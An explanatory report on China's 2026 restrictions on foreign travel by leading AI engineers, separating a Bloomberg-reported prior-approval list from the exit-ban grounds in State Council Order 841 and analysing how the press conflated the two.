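# China's approval requirement for foreign travel by leading AI engineers

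## Which rules limit foreign travel by Chinese AI engineers?

In 2026 the Chinese government limited foreign travel by some of the country's leading AI engineers in two ways. Officials told selected founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, that they need permission to go abroad. Bloomberg News reported this in May, citing anonymous sources, and no Chinese authority has published the requirement. Then, on 31 July, the State Council, China's cabinet, published Order 841, a regulation on leaving and entering the country. Since 15 September, ministries have been able to use it to bar citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security.

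Both measures are meant to keep valuable technology in the country, and some people may be subject to both. In August 2026, press reports conflated the two and described a nonexistent law of 15 September that required engineers at Alibaba and DeepSeek to ask permission before they travel.

### What the engineers know

Alibaba is a Chinese technology group that grew out of online shopping. It develops the Qwen family of AI models and makes AI chips under the name T-Head. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* described the chips as a growing domestic alternative to those of the US company Nvidia. DeepSeek, a much smaller firm in Hangzhou, makes language models and a chatbot that topped app-store downloads in 2025.

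Both companies let anyone download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many Qwen and DeepSeek models and run the models on their own machines. ChinaTechNews.com pointed out in *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) that people and developers around the world were already using DeepSeek's models. Restricting the travel of the engineers who built these models may therefore seem odd.

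But someone who downloads a model's weights cannot tell from them which data the engineers kept or threw out, what they did when a training run on thousands of chips started to go wrong, or which promising ideas failed after three months of work. Published papers explain some of this, but the rest is tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that documents do not capture. A rival who hires one of these engineers can skip some of the failed experiments. The engineer may also know about the next model, whose weights nobody outside the company has, and in Alibaba's case about chip designs that the company does not give away.

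Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that US technology companies were offering salaries "in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars". These salaries are only a rough guide to the value of Chinese know-how, because companies are paying for talent for future work as well as knowledge of past work. But companies would not pay this much for what they could get from files that are free to download.

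### Four degrees of control

A government worried about this knowledge leaving the country has several options short of closing its border. Four degrees of control are relevant here, from mild to strict.

The mildest restriction is advice not to travel. An engineer who ignores it breaks no rule, although a warning from the authorities may be hard to ignore. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* reports that Chinese officials advised AI executives in March 2025 not to travel to the United States, because the officials feared data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff.

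Another rule requires engineers to tell the authorities where they are going before they travel, but not to get approval. Some AI engineers at private companies had been under this reporting duty for some time before 2026, according to Bloomberg's sources in the May story, which The Straits Times ran as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* contrasts this duty with the newer measure, saying that engineers who only had to report trips could still go abroad as they needed.

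Prior approval means that an engineer must ask before each trip and can't leave unless officials agree. This is stricter than a duty to report, which lets the engineer travel without waiting for a reply. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that prior approval is required for people on an unpublished list, called the approval list from here on.

An exit ban is the strictest of the four. It is an official decision, enforced at the border, that a named person may not leave China. While it lasts, it covers every destination and purpose. The best-known AI case involves Manus, a startup that began in China and moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities barred two of its co-founders from leaving while reviewing the company's sale to Meta, the Financial Times reported in March 2026. That was half a year before Order 841 took effect, but a national law in force since 2013, the Exit and Entry Administration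 Law, already provided for exit bans.

These degrees can overlap in practice. If officials refuse someone's every request, prior approval amounts to a ban. Companies have also asked top researchers to hand over their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, and someone without a passport cannot go abroad even if no official has banned them from leaving. The restrictions still differ in law. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain the difference for public officials, whose employers often keep their travel documents. An official who skips the employer's approval or fails to return a passport generally faces an internal matter at work. Border officers enforce an exit ban only after a competent authority has formally imposed it and notified them.

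News reports often miss these distinctions. AI Productivity's *China Restricts Overseas Travel for AI Researchers at Alibaba and DeepSeek* described China as "blocking" the researchers from travelling. A Globe and Mail story, reposted by ChinaTechNews.com as *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), said Beijing had reportedly prevented senior AI engineers from going abroad, and linked to a Reuters item as support. That item, Ghosh's *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026), relayed only that they would need approval. Needing approval is a serious restriction, but some applicants may get it.

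### Two measures side by side

The table below shows how the approval requirement differs from the part of Order 841 that matters most to engineers.

| | Approval requirement | Order 841 (technology provision) |
|---|---|---|
| How the public knows of it | Anonymous sources, in Bloomberg's story of 26 May 2026 | Official text, published 31 July 2026 |
| In force | Since earlier in 2026 | Since 15 September 2026 |
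| Who falls under it | People on an unpublished approval list | Any Chinese citizen |
| What triggers it | Officials' view of a person's importance to the country | A violation of export-control or technology-trade rules that may endanger industrial or technological security |
| Degree of control | Prior approval | Exit ban |

The row on triggers matters most to an individual. An engineer who is on the approval list and has broken no rule must ask before flying to a conference in Singapore, but the technology provision of Order 841 gives no ministry grounds to stop her. Someone who is not on the list but has sent controlled source code to a foreign partner without a licence does not need to ask before a trip, but he may find at the airport that the Commerce Ministry, which runs China's export controls, has decided on an exit ban. Both measures can apply to an engineer who is on the list and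 has also broken the rules, and neither restricts one who is off the list and has a clean record.

The evidence for the two columns is very uneven. Anyone can read Order 841, in Chinese or in English translation. The evidence for the approval requirement is Bloomberg's reporting, which Reuters relayed the same day but could not immediately verify. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer Bloomberg's requests for comment. Most of the many outlets that later ran the story were repeating Bloomberg, so the amount of coverage can make it seem more widely confirmed than it is.

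According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, China's published outbound investment rules, in force since 1 July 2026, also restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad, or having them give technical guidance or training across borders, in relation to prohibited exports. The rules cover work that companies send staff abroad to do, and do not create a list of engineers who need permission for a private trip.

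### How the press merged them

When Order 841 reached the news at the start of August, journalists connected it with the competition for AI talent. South Korea's Herald Business, in *China tightens exit rules to curb technology and talent outflows*, correctly described the trigger for an exit ban as a violation of export-control or technology-trade rules. It added that many observers saw the regulation as an effort to keep semiconductor and AI talent at home. The Globe and Mail moved from the new exit bans to the May report on AI engineers within a few sentences. Neither outlet wrote that the regulation had created the approval requirement, but readers could have got that impression from a quick reading.

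On 11 August the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua, citing the technology site Wccftech, reported in *Нові правила для сфери ШІ в Китаї* ("New rules for the AI sector in China") that new rules would take effect on 15 September and that specialists at Alibaba and DeepSeek would then need a separate government permit to go abroad. The next two sentences, which 24tv.ua credited to Bloomberg's sources, are close to a translation of the May story: agencies have begun to restrict people in advanced AI work whom they consider strategically important, and these people need approval before they travel.

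The date therefore comes from Order 841, and the duty comes from a Bloomberg report that was eleven weeks old. The text contradicts itself as a result, since a duty that agencies have already begun to impose cannot also first take effect on 15 September. Neither the Wccftech article nor any August 2026 Bloomberg story that links the two has been found, so it is unclear whether Wccftech or 24tv.ua combined them.

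Bloomberg treats the approval requirement and the exit-ban rules as separate measures. Its 28 September article, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, reported that China had extended the prior-approval requirement to relatives of some engineers and executives. It described the family requirement as "not an outright ban on travel" and said China was "also separately implementing" the exit-ban rules, which had taken effect on 15 September.

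No published rule of 15 September 2026 requires AI engineers as a group to seek approval before going abroad. The official announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), mentions neither AI engineers nor an approval requirement for them. In the English version published by the newsletter Sinocism, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), Article 4 makes the technology-related exit ban depend on a violation. Article 2 provides for travel advice, and officials may try to dissuade people from visiting the most dangerous places, but the dangers it lists are ones such as war, crime and epidemics, not technology leaks.

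Song and Guan, the Han Kun lawyers, read the regulation the same way. They write that it brings in no completely new system of exit approval, and that the authorities may not stop people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. Their Chinese original, *841 号令深度解读* (2026), states a little more exactly that the order adds no *general* exit approval. This is a law firm's interpretation and does not bind any ministry, but the timing supports it. Officials were already telling people about the approval requirement in May, two months before the State Council published Order 841 and almost four before it took effect, so the requirement cannot have come from the regulation.

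A milder form of the confusion lasted into September. On the day the regulation took effect, the Thai site RYT9 relayed a report by the Japanese agency Kyodo that the new rules target executives and engineers at technology companies (*จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล*). Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, wrote that the restrictions specifically target professionals in batteries, rare earths and AI, and that the authorities can stop people from leaving "if their expertise threatens" industrial and technological security. Article 4 concerns what a person has done, but on Prior's account a person's expertise would be enough. The approval list, unlike Article 4, is reportedly based on an official's judgement of how important a person is.

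The claim about targets has some merit, because engineers who work with controlled technology have far more chances to break export rules than most travellers do. Song and Guan name research staff in AI and integrated circuits among those who should take particular care before a trip. The wording also gives officials discretion. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, warned in ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) that the authorities define national security so broadly that people could easily face bans without the procedural protections in the text. In September, China's internet regulator responded to public worries by saying that the measures are aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not at ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel. On that account, an AI engineer with a clean record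 should count as an ordinary citizen under Order 841, but may still need permission for the same trip because of an unpublished list.

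## Who needs approval before travelling, and how does it work?

Most public information about the approval requirement comes from Bloomberg's stories of May and September 2026, so their exact wording matters. Some outlets changed that wording when they retold the stories.

### The people on the list

Bloomberg's May story, which The Straits Times carried in full, named Alibaba and DeepSeek only as examples of the private companies where people on the list work, and it named no individuals. "Private" here means not state-owned, although Alibaba's shares trade publicly on the New York and Hong Kong stock exchanges.

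The sources said officials put people on the list because they judge them critically important to the country, and do not go by rank or employer alone. At state-owned companies, which are known for holding the passports of their senior executives, the restriction comes with the post. Under the reported criterion, a 27-year-old who plans the training runs for Alibaba's next Qwen model could easily be listed ahead of the head of a delivery business there, who would come first if officials went by rank.

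An engineer therefore cannot tell whether she needs approval by looking up her job title in a regulation, and she may only learn that she is on the list when an official tells her. Moving to another company would not necessarily take her off it. Rank and employer probably still matter, because Bloomberg's sources said only that officials look beyond them. Nobody has reported how officials measure importance. They might consider a person's access to unreleased models or knowledge of chip designs, or they might ask the company.

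Bloomberg's sources also did not know how much of the industry the restrictions would reach, how senior a person has to be, or which roles officials might add later. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, also called these details unclear. The only figure in circulation comes from The Next Web, which wrote that the affected group was growing from a handful of DeepSeek staff to several thousand researchers. It gave no source, and the number does not appear in Bloomberg's text. Bloomberg's phrase "top AI professionals" suggests a smaller group, but that is also a guess.

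The starting date is almost as vague. Bloomberg wrote in May that agencies "have begun" to impose the restrictions, and in September that the restrictions had been in place since earlier in 2026. Officials therefore probably gave the first notices between January and May.

### Spouses and children

Bloomberg reported on 28 September that the requirement had been extended to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives whose work the authorities consider paramount to state security. It applies even to short trips. Agencies had recently begun to inform the people affected, including prominent startup founders and the heads of strategically important companies in AI-related fields. Two of the sources said that government departments had already told several people to get approval for family travel.

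Bloomberg had not mentioned chip executives in May. Officials also seem to set a higher bar for restricting someone's family than for putting that person on the list. In May, people could be listed for doing advanced AI work that officials considered strategically important. The people who Bloomberg said in September had heard about the family requirement had all founded or run a company. The sources did not know whether the families of everyone on the list must comply, so the husband of a DeepSeek researcher who needs permission to travel may still be able to go abroad without it.

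The "several people" are only those whom officials had notified by late September. Bloomberg's sources say Beijing plans to add relevant individuals to "the list" over time. "The list" could mean the whole approval list or only the group whose families also need permission.

Bloomberg gave spouses and children as examples of "direct relatives", which leaves open whether parents or adult children count. The requirement would affect relatives who already live abroad only if they came back to visit. A daughter who studies in London and comes home for the summer, for example, would presumably need permission to fly back for the autumn term, though nobody has reported such a case. Officials seem to have informed the executives and not their relatives, and it is unclear which of them has to apply.

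Bloomberg gave no reason for the extension to families, Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao noted in *中美AI競賽｜人才「保衛戰」燒向家人？* ("China–US AI race: is the battle to keep talent spreading to families?"), an overview republished by Hong Kong's HK01. The overview also quotes Rush Doshi, director of the China Strategy Initiative at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Doshi wrote on X that the step shocked him. When someone replied that China had already restricted academics' travel, he answered that the new restrictions were more institutionalised, reached more people and, as far as he knew, were the first to extend to families. He also pointed to China's other recent steps to limit the flow of technology abroad.

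According to Bloomberg, the older limits on nuclear scientists and other key personnel also affect their relatives, so the claim about families is too strong. The government's use of such limits on the families of people at private companies appears to be new.

### Travel advice and passports before 2026

Officials were already influencing the travel plans of AI executives in 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal report from late February 2025. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) summarised the report for Reuters. Officials were discouraging executives in AI and other sensitive industries, such as robotics, from visiting the United States or its allies unless a trip was absolutely necessary. They worried about leaks and about a foreign government detaining an executive to gain leverage over China, as they believed had happened when Canada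 arrested a Huawei executive at Washington's request in 2018.

The Journal's sources said there was no outright ban. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*, the sources said authorities gave the instructions in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek have their headquarters. GZERO Media (2025) also described the instructions as warnings from officials in the technology hubs. Local officials may have been delivering a message from the central government, or they may have had some freedom in what they told people.

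The Journal reported two cases that suggest how the advice affected travel. The founder of a major AI startup, whom the Journal did not name, cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 after instructions from Beijing, so in that case the advice had the same effect as a refusal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, but it is less clear whether the advice was the reason. The Asia Business Daily presented his decision as a result of the advice, while Timsina relayed only that he had declined. His company had become world-famous a few weeks earlier, so he may have had other reasons to stay at home.

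Executives who decided to travel anyway had to report their plans before leaving and, on their return, brief the authorities on what they had done and whom they had met. This is the most detailed description available of a duty to report trips. It probably overlaps with the older reporting duty that Bloomberg's sources mentioned in 2026, although the Journal's account concerned executives visiting the United States and allied countries, while Bloomberg's concerned engineers and foreign travel in general. Bloomberg's sources added that approval had not "necessarily" been required for those trips, so a few people may have needed it even before 2026.

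DeepSeek went further. In March 2025, Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu reported in The Information that the company's executives had in recent weeks forbidden some of the staff who research and develop its models from travelling abroad freely, citing three people familiar with DeepSeek. NDTV, citing the same story, reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding key employees' passports so that they could not leave the country without approval.

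It is uncertain who ordered DeepSeek's travel restrictions. The Information's sources described a decision by company executives, but the executives may have been acting on government instructions. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* left open whether the order came from the company or the authorities. Two other people told The Information that, around the same time, the Zhejiang government had begun to screen potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person. That makes a government role in the travel restrictions more plausible, but DeepSeek also had its own reasons to keep its engineers away from foreign recruiters.

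The number of employees who gave up their passports is also unknown, but it cannot have been large, because DeepSeek had only about 130 staff by The Decoder's count.

Some later reports describe passport collection as more widespread than the evidence supports. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, said that other private AI companies were also collecting passports, but Bloomberg's story mentions passports only in describing state-owned enterprises. The Next Web also said the DeepSeek restrictions began "earlier this year", when they were more than a year old. The only good evidence of a private AI company holding passports therefore concerns DeepSeek in 2025.

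These reports suggest that controls became stricter, from advice in 2024 to prior approval in 2026. But the measures applied to different groups, and no source has described one as replacing another. An executive on the approval list may still have to brief officials after every trip, and DeepSeek may still be holding its engineers' passports.

### From the notice to the airport

No report describes how officials tell researchers on the approval list that they need permission to travel abroad. They could do it by letter, in a meeting or through the researcher's employer. Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reports that the two Manus co-founders learned of their exit bans in person, after officials at the state planning commission in Beijing had questioned them. No comparable account exists from anyone on the approval list.

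The engineer then has to find out which agency to ask. In May Bloomberg referred to the "relevant authorities", and in September to approval "from Beijing", which may just mean the central government. Only MLex's *China tightens exit controls on top AI talent amid US tech rivalry* (2026) names an agency. MLex, a news service that covers regulation, reported on 3 June that the measures came from the Exit-Entry Administration under the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry.

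This is plausible because the exit and entry authorities issue passports and check travellers at the border, so they could enforce such a requirement. They seem less suited to judging whose work on language models matters most to the country. Another body may choose the names, or have to agree before the police authorities approve a trip. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the technology sector, is an obvious candidate. Bloomberg asked it for comment on both stories, which suggests only that the reporters thought it might know something.

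What the researcher has to submit is also unknown. Under the 2025 arrangement, executives reported their plans in advance, and officials will probably want at least that from her. They may also want the text of her talk or a list of the people she expects to meet, but no source mentions either.

There is also no information on how long a decision takes. An engineer who applies ten weeks before a conference would miss it if officials took three months to answer, even if they never refused the trip. Slow decisions can rule out short-notice trips too, such as a visit to a customer or an investor.

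It is also unclear how officials decide which trips to allow, because the reported criterion only covers who is put on the list. They might look mainly at the destination. The 2025 advice was specifically about the United States and its allies, whereas Bloomberg described the 2026 requirement as applying to overseas travel in general. A trip to Singapore, which is not a formal US ally, would not have been covered by the advice but now needs approval. The reports do not make clear whether Hong Kong counts as overseas.

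Bloomberg's sources in May did not distinguish between holidays and research visits, though officials might treat them differently. The extension to families suggests that private trips matter to the authorities too, since an executive's spouse or child will mostly travel for personal reasons.

No one has publicly described an approval or a refusal, so the lack of reported refusals does not show that officials usually agree. People on the list have good reasons not to discuss their applications with journalists, and some may not apply because they expect a refusal or do not want to draw attention. Prior approval could be a formality for most trips or close to a ban. It is also unknown whether someone can appeal against a refusal or ask to come off the list.

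If the researcher tries to fly to Vienna without approval, the consequences are hard to predict, because neither the requirement nor any penalty has been published. If her employer holds her passport, she will not be able to leave. If she has it, officers could stop her at the border only if an authority had already imposed an exit ban. Song and Guan read Order 841 as not allowing a ban based on her job alone. An agency might try to rely on the broader national-security ground in the older Exit and Entry Administration Law. It could also pressure her company or refuse her next request without invoking any law. All of this is conjecture, because there is no report of anyone on the list leaving without approval.

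### How far to trust the reports

The Wall Street Journal, The Information and Bloomberg each had their own sources for a different part of this story, and it is unlikely that all three were wrong about the general direction. The evidence for prior approval is weaker and comes from Bloomberg and, to some extent, MLex. MLex's article appeared eight days after Bloomberg's and names the same two companies, so it may partly repeat the earlier story. But "MLex has learned" normally indicates original reporting, and MLex names an agency that Bloomberg does not. Bloomberg is the only source for the extension to families.

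Ghosh's item notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the May story. This is a standard caution when one news agency repeats another's exclusive, and it does not mean that Reuters had found a reason to doubt the report. Independent confirmation from Reuters would still have made the case much stronger, and none has emerged.

Bloomberg did not say how many anonymous sources it had spoken to in May, or whether they were officials, company staff or engineers on the list. The Information, reporting on DeepSeek, cited three people for the travel restrictions and two others for the screening of investors.

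Bloomberg's sources could say what officials had told people, but not how long the list was or which roles would come next. They may have received a notice themselves or worked with someone who had, though an official who knew the whole list might also have kept its length from a reporter. If the sources did learn about the notices in one of the first two ways, their account of the notices deserves more trust than their account of Beijing's plans, such as the intention to add more names.

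Neither the government nor the companies have helped settle the matter. The industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg in May or to its fax in September. Information Age also contacted Alibaba and DeepSeek but had no reply before it published.

The lack of comment is weak evidence either way. A Chinese company would be reluctant to publicly confirm or deny a security measure, even though it has an interest in denying a false report that could put off researchers it wants to hire. The State Council Information Office, the government's press office, had not immediately answered Reuters about the travel advice in 2025 either.

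The Foreign Ministry has made no known comment on the approval list, though a reporter may have asked about it at one of the ministry's regular press briefings without any outlet printing the answer. The internet regulator's reassurance in September was about the published exit-ban rules, not the list.

No new report on the list seems to have appeared between the start of October and early December 2026, so it is unknown whether officials have added the names that Bloomberg's sources expected, or how many families now need permission to travel.

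## What does the regulation in force since 15 September 2026 allow?

Three of Order 841's 19 articles matter to a Chinese engineer who wants to travel. Article 3 covers what officers may ask and check, Article 4 lists grounds for an exit ban, and Article 6 covers what officials must tell the person they have banned. Most of the other articles have little to do with engineers and deal with safety warnings for tourists, foreigners who lie on visa applications, and agencies that handle passport and visa paperwork for a fee.

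The State Council adopted the regulation on 29 June 2026 and Premier Li Qiang signed it on 22 July, according to the promulgation notice. It ranks below the Exit and Entry Administration Law (the 2013 law), which already contained several grounds for exit bans. Much of the disagreement about Order 841 concerns how much it adds to those grounds.

### The official explanation

On the day of publication, officials from the Justice Ministry, the Public Security Ministry and the National Immigration Administration explained the regulation in a question-and-answer text carried by Xinhua. They said new problems had appeared since 2013 and the State Council was dealing with the most urgent first. Wars, disasters and epidemics had put Chinese travellers at risk, and some foreigners had used false papers to enter China. The number of paperwork agencies had also grown quickly after the state stopped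 licensing them in 2018, and the authorities no longer knew how many there were.

The officials mentioned technology only briefly, in their answer about Chinese citizens leaving the country. They first described people who were tricked into going abroad, or who lied about their reasons, and ended up in cross-border gambling or telephone and online fraud. They then mentioned people who leave in breach of the rules and illegally transfer technology abroad, which endangers industrial and technological security.

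The rule in Article 4 is wider than this description. It can apply to someone who left China legally or never left. For example, an engineer who emails a controlled file from Hangzhou may have broken an export rule.

UDN's *15日起「閉關鎖國」？* (2026) ("Closing the country from the 15th?") reported on 10 September that the three agencies had called online claims that China was closing itself off a misreading of the regulation. The agencies said people with proper reasons to travel, such as tourism, family visits, business or study, would get their documents as usual. These reasons cover most of the trips an AI engineer is likely to make. Less reassuringly, UDN also reported that the rules provide for dissuading "abnormal" travellers in advance. Articles 2 to 4 contain no such category, and the agencies' statement did not define it.

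The day before the regulation took effect, Lin Yongsheng (2026) wrote in the official newspaper Legal Daily that its principle was to protect lawful travel and crack down on unlawful travel. On the Justice Ministry's website, the law professor Cheng Xiezhong called the regulation's grounds for exit bans highly necessary and urgent for protecting national security, according to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States.

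### Questions, documents and electronic data

Under Article 3, the reasons a traveller gives for leaving must be true and lawful. Officers checking her identity and reasons may question her and ask for documents and electronic data, and she must cooperate. If she gives false papers or makes a false statement, they may refuse to issue her a travel document or stop her from leaving.

The 2013 law already let officers question people on the spot if they suspected a breach of exit and entry rules, and inspect what travellers carried when national security or border order required it. Article 3 of the new regulation does not require suspicion, but officers may check travellers only to verify their identity and reason for travel.

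The reference to electronic data is new, according to Chen, Duan and Xie (2026), three other lawyers at Han Kun. Song and Guan call it one of the regulation's most substantive changes and expect officials mainly to compare databases of passport use, past trips and household registration. But the wording also covers an email on an engineer's phone inviting her to a job interview. Article 3 does not specify how much of the phone an officer may read. Article 9 requires officials to keep confidential any business secrets they come across, which matters if the phone holds unreleased code.

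Suppose the engineer is going to Singapore for the interview but tells the officer she is going on holiday. Order 841 does not prohibit looking for a job abroad, but the officer may now stop her for lying. If she tells the truth, Article 3 gives him no obvious reason to stop her. Article 3 has no separate penalty for declining to answer, but an officer would probably treat her silence as refusing border inspection, and the 2013 law bars people who refuse inspection from leaving.

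Critics said border officers would move from checking papers to checking motives, according to a Radio France Internationale report relayed in World Journal's *中19條出入境新規9月上路 危國安者禁出境惹廣泛憂慮* ("China's 19-article exit and entry rules start in September, with wide concern over exit bans for endangering national security"). The criticism has some merit, because an officer who may verify the reason for a trip will sometimes have to decide whether to believe it.

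Companies and individuals who write an invitation or other supporting letter for a traveller are also responsible for its truth. Under Article 11 of the official Chinese text, an individual who issues a false letter faces a fine of 5,000 to 10,000 yuan. An organisation faces 10,000 to 50,000 yuan, and the managers responsible can be fined personally. These sums are trivial for a company as large as Alibaba, but the risk of a personal fine may lead a manager to read a letter more carefully before signing it.

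Lying to obtain a passport carries its own penalties under the 2013 law, including 10 to 15 days of detention in serious cases. That detention can lead to an exit ban under Article 4.

Lawyers differ on how to classify a refusal under Article 3. Chen, Duan and Xie count it among the new circumstances in which a citizen may not leave, while Song and Guan distinguish it from the exit bans in Article 4. Song and Guan's distinction seems more useful, because Article 3 sets no duration for a refusal and it appears to apply only to the trip or application in question.

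### Three grounds for an exit ban

Article 4 lists three situations in which officials may ban a Chinese citizen from leaving.

| Ground | What the person has done | Who decides | Length of ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border offences | Served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the penalty |
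| Conduct abroad | Committed unlawful or criminal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department, or the person's provincial government after verification by an embassy or similar body | Six months to three years from return to China |
| Technology | Broken export-control, technology-trade or similar rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The Commerce Ministry or another State Council department | No stated term |

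Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026), a New York-based group, objected to the ground on conduct abroad because officials can ban someone without a court, charge, defence or verdict, and the person finds out only after coming home. The first part of this objection applies equally to the technology ground, since a ministry decides on its own and a judge becomes involved only if the banned person sues.

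The technology ground has several parts, and a ban is lawful under it only if all of them are met.

Article 4 applies only to Chinese citizens. China does not recognise dual nationality, so an engineer who has settled in Canada and become a Canadian citizen is outside it. He might still be stopped from leaving China after a visit. CISTEC (2026), Japan's Center for Information on Security Trade Controls, notes that a separate article of the 2013 law covers exit bans on foreigners and might apply to those who break export rules.

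The person must also have broken a rule. Article 4 names the rules on export control and on technology imports and exports, then adds *deng* ("and so on"), which usually leaves a list open. Sinocism's translation has "or other regulations". The outbound-investment rules are probably included, and Chen, Duan and Xie see the technology ground as a way to enforce those rules' limits on sending technical staff abroad. Breaking an unrelated rule, such as one on income tax, should not count. What counts as a breach depends on the export rules, which the next section covers.

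Article 4 does not require a court or any agency to have punished the violation. The ground on border offences applies only to someone who has served administrative detention, so the drafters could have required an earlier penalty here too. The ministry seeking the ban can apparently also decide that a violation took place. The violation does not have to be deliberate or serious.

It is unclear whether breaches before 15 September count. China's Legislation Law generally bars retroactive rules, which would help an engineer who sent a file in 2025. The ministry could argue that a ban protects against a present danger and does not punish the old act.

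The breach must be one that "may endanger" industrial or technological security, neither of which Article 4 defines. An AI company's training methods could matter to both, but so could much ordinary commercial technology. The word "may" makes this ground easier to meet than the one on conduct abroad, which requires acts that actually endanger security. A ministry does not have to show that a foreign company used the code, or even that anyone opened the file.

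In Sinocism's translation, and in Song and Guan's paraphrase, the danger comes from the breach rather than the trip. On that reading, the ministry could ban an engineer from travelling even if he has already sent everything he had and keeping him at home would protect nothing more. The Chinese sentence is compact enough that a lawyer could argue that the danger must be linked to the trip, and a court might find that sensible.

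Finally, a department of the State Council has to decide that an engineer's breach threatens technological security. County-level police offices can refuse a traveller under Article 3 and decide on bans for border offences, but they cannot make this decision. This rules out World Journal's claim that the power to restrict exit had moved down to county level. The claim appears to come from the definition of "immigration authorities", which includes those offices, as UDN's *中國出入境新規9月15日實施 涉管制技術者難出國門* ("China's new exit and entry rules take effect on 15 September, and people with controlled technology will find it hard to leave") explains.

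### A ban with no stated end

Zhou (2026) points out in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, a note for the law firm DLA Piper, that the technology ground for keeping someone in China has no fixed time limit. Someone who served ten days in detention for passport fraud can be kept in China for at most three years for that offence. An engineer who breaks an export rule could in principle be kept longer, even if he has never been punished for anything.

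The ban can still end, because Article 65 of the 2013 law requires the authority that imposed it to lift it promptly once the circumstances behind it no longer exist. It is hard to say when that happens in a technology case. Although the breach cannot be undone, the danger can pass, because AI code becomes outdated quickly. If an engineer leaked a model's training code and his company replaces that code two years later, he has a good argument that the ban should end.

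He may have to make that argument himself, because neither Article 4 nor Article 65 sets a date on which the ministry must review the case. An official who lifts a ban too early also risks more blame than one who leaves it in place.

Some cases could fall under two of the grounds. An engineer who handed over controlled code while working in Singapore has arguably committed both an unlawful act abroad and an export violation. Under the ground for conduct abroad, the ministry has to show an actual danger to national security and interests, and the ban lasts at most three years from the engineer's return. Under the technology ground, a possible danger to technological security is enough, and the ban has no stated time limit. The ministry would probably prefer the technology ground when it can choose.

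### What Article 12 already allowed

Article 12 of the 2013 law lists six situations in which a Chinese citizen may not leave the country. The first four cover people who lack valid documents or refuse inspection; suspects or defendants in criminal cases and people who have not finished a sentence; people whom a court has barred from leaving because of an open civil case; and people with certain earlier border offences or removals from other countries. The fifth covers anyone who may endanger national security and interests, if a State Council department decides that the person may not leave. The sixth covers other situations set out in laws or in administrative regulations, which the State Council issues.

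The sixth point lets the State Council add grounds without going back to the legislature. Officials said in July that the 2013 law authorizes the grounds in Order 841, and they probably meant this provision.

The fifth point is more important for engineers because it does not require the person to have broken any rule. Since 2013 a ministry has been able to bar an engineer from leaving if it decides that his departure may endanger national security and interests. The technology ground is narrower, because it requires a violation and is limited to two kinds of security.

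CISTEC, which mentions the reported Manus bans, reads Article 4 of Order 841 as a clear legal basis for bans on people who may endanger national security, even when they have not broken a specific rule such as an export control. The text of Article 4 does not support this, because the technology ground requires a breach and the ground for conduct abroad requires unlawful acts. CISTEC's description does fit the fifth point of Article 12, which could be used long before the Manus case.

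Song and Guan's view that nobody may be kept in China solely because of occupation or employer is right about Article 4 but too strong as a description of Chinese law as a whole. It follows from the technology ground in Article 4, since a job is not a violation. But nothing in Order 841 forbids a ban based solely on a person's job, and the fifth point of Article 12 does not exclude the job as a reason for seeing a danger. A ministry could decide that an engineer who knows the design of an unreleased chip may endanger national security if she leaves, and it would hardly need to mention a breach. Song and Guan cite this provision as the existing basis for exit restrictions.

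The text of Order 841 supports the claim that it creates no new general system of exit approval. Articles 1 to 6 do not require citizens to seek a ministry's permission before a trip. Article 12 does not create such a system either, since its fifth point concerns a decision that a particular person may not leave.

The regulation newly allows border officers to test the reason for a citizen's trip. World Journal reports that some internet users think it turns travel abroad from a personal right into something the state permits, but the 2013 law already required citizens to have their papers checked and get border officers' permission before leaving.

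### How much discretion is left?

Critics mainly complain that the standards are vague. World Journal, again drawing on Radio France Internationale, argues that officials can stop a person once they decide that he "may" do something. But the technology ground requires an actual breach, and only the danger can be uncertain. Officials therefore cannot use it to stop a law-abiding engineer on the suspicion that he might one day leak code.

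The complaint is fairer as a criticism of how the breach is established. Export rules for technology can be hard to apply to conversations and know-how, no outside body has to confirm the violation, and the link to security is loose. A ministry that wants to keep a particular engineer in China may be able to find a breach in his past work. The condition protects an engineer who has handled little controlled technology more than one who has spent ten years on international projects.

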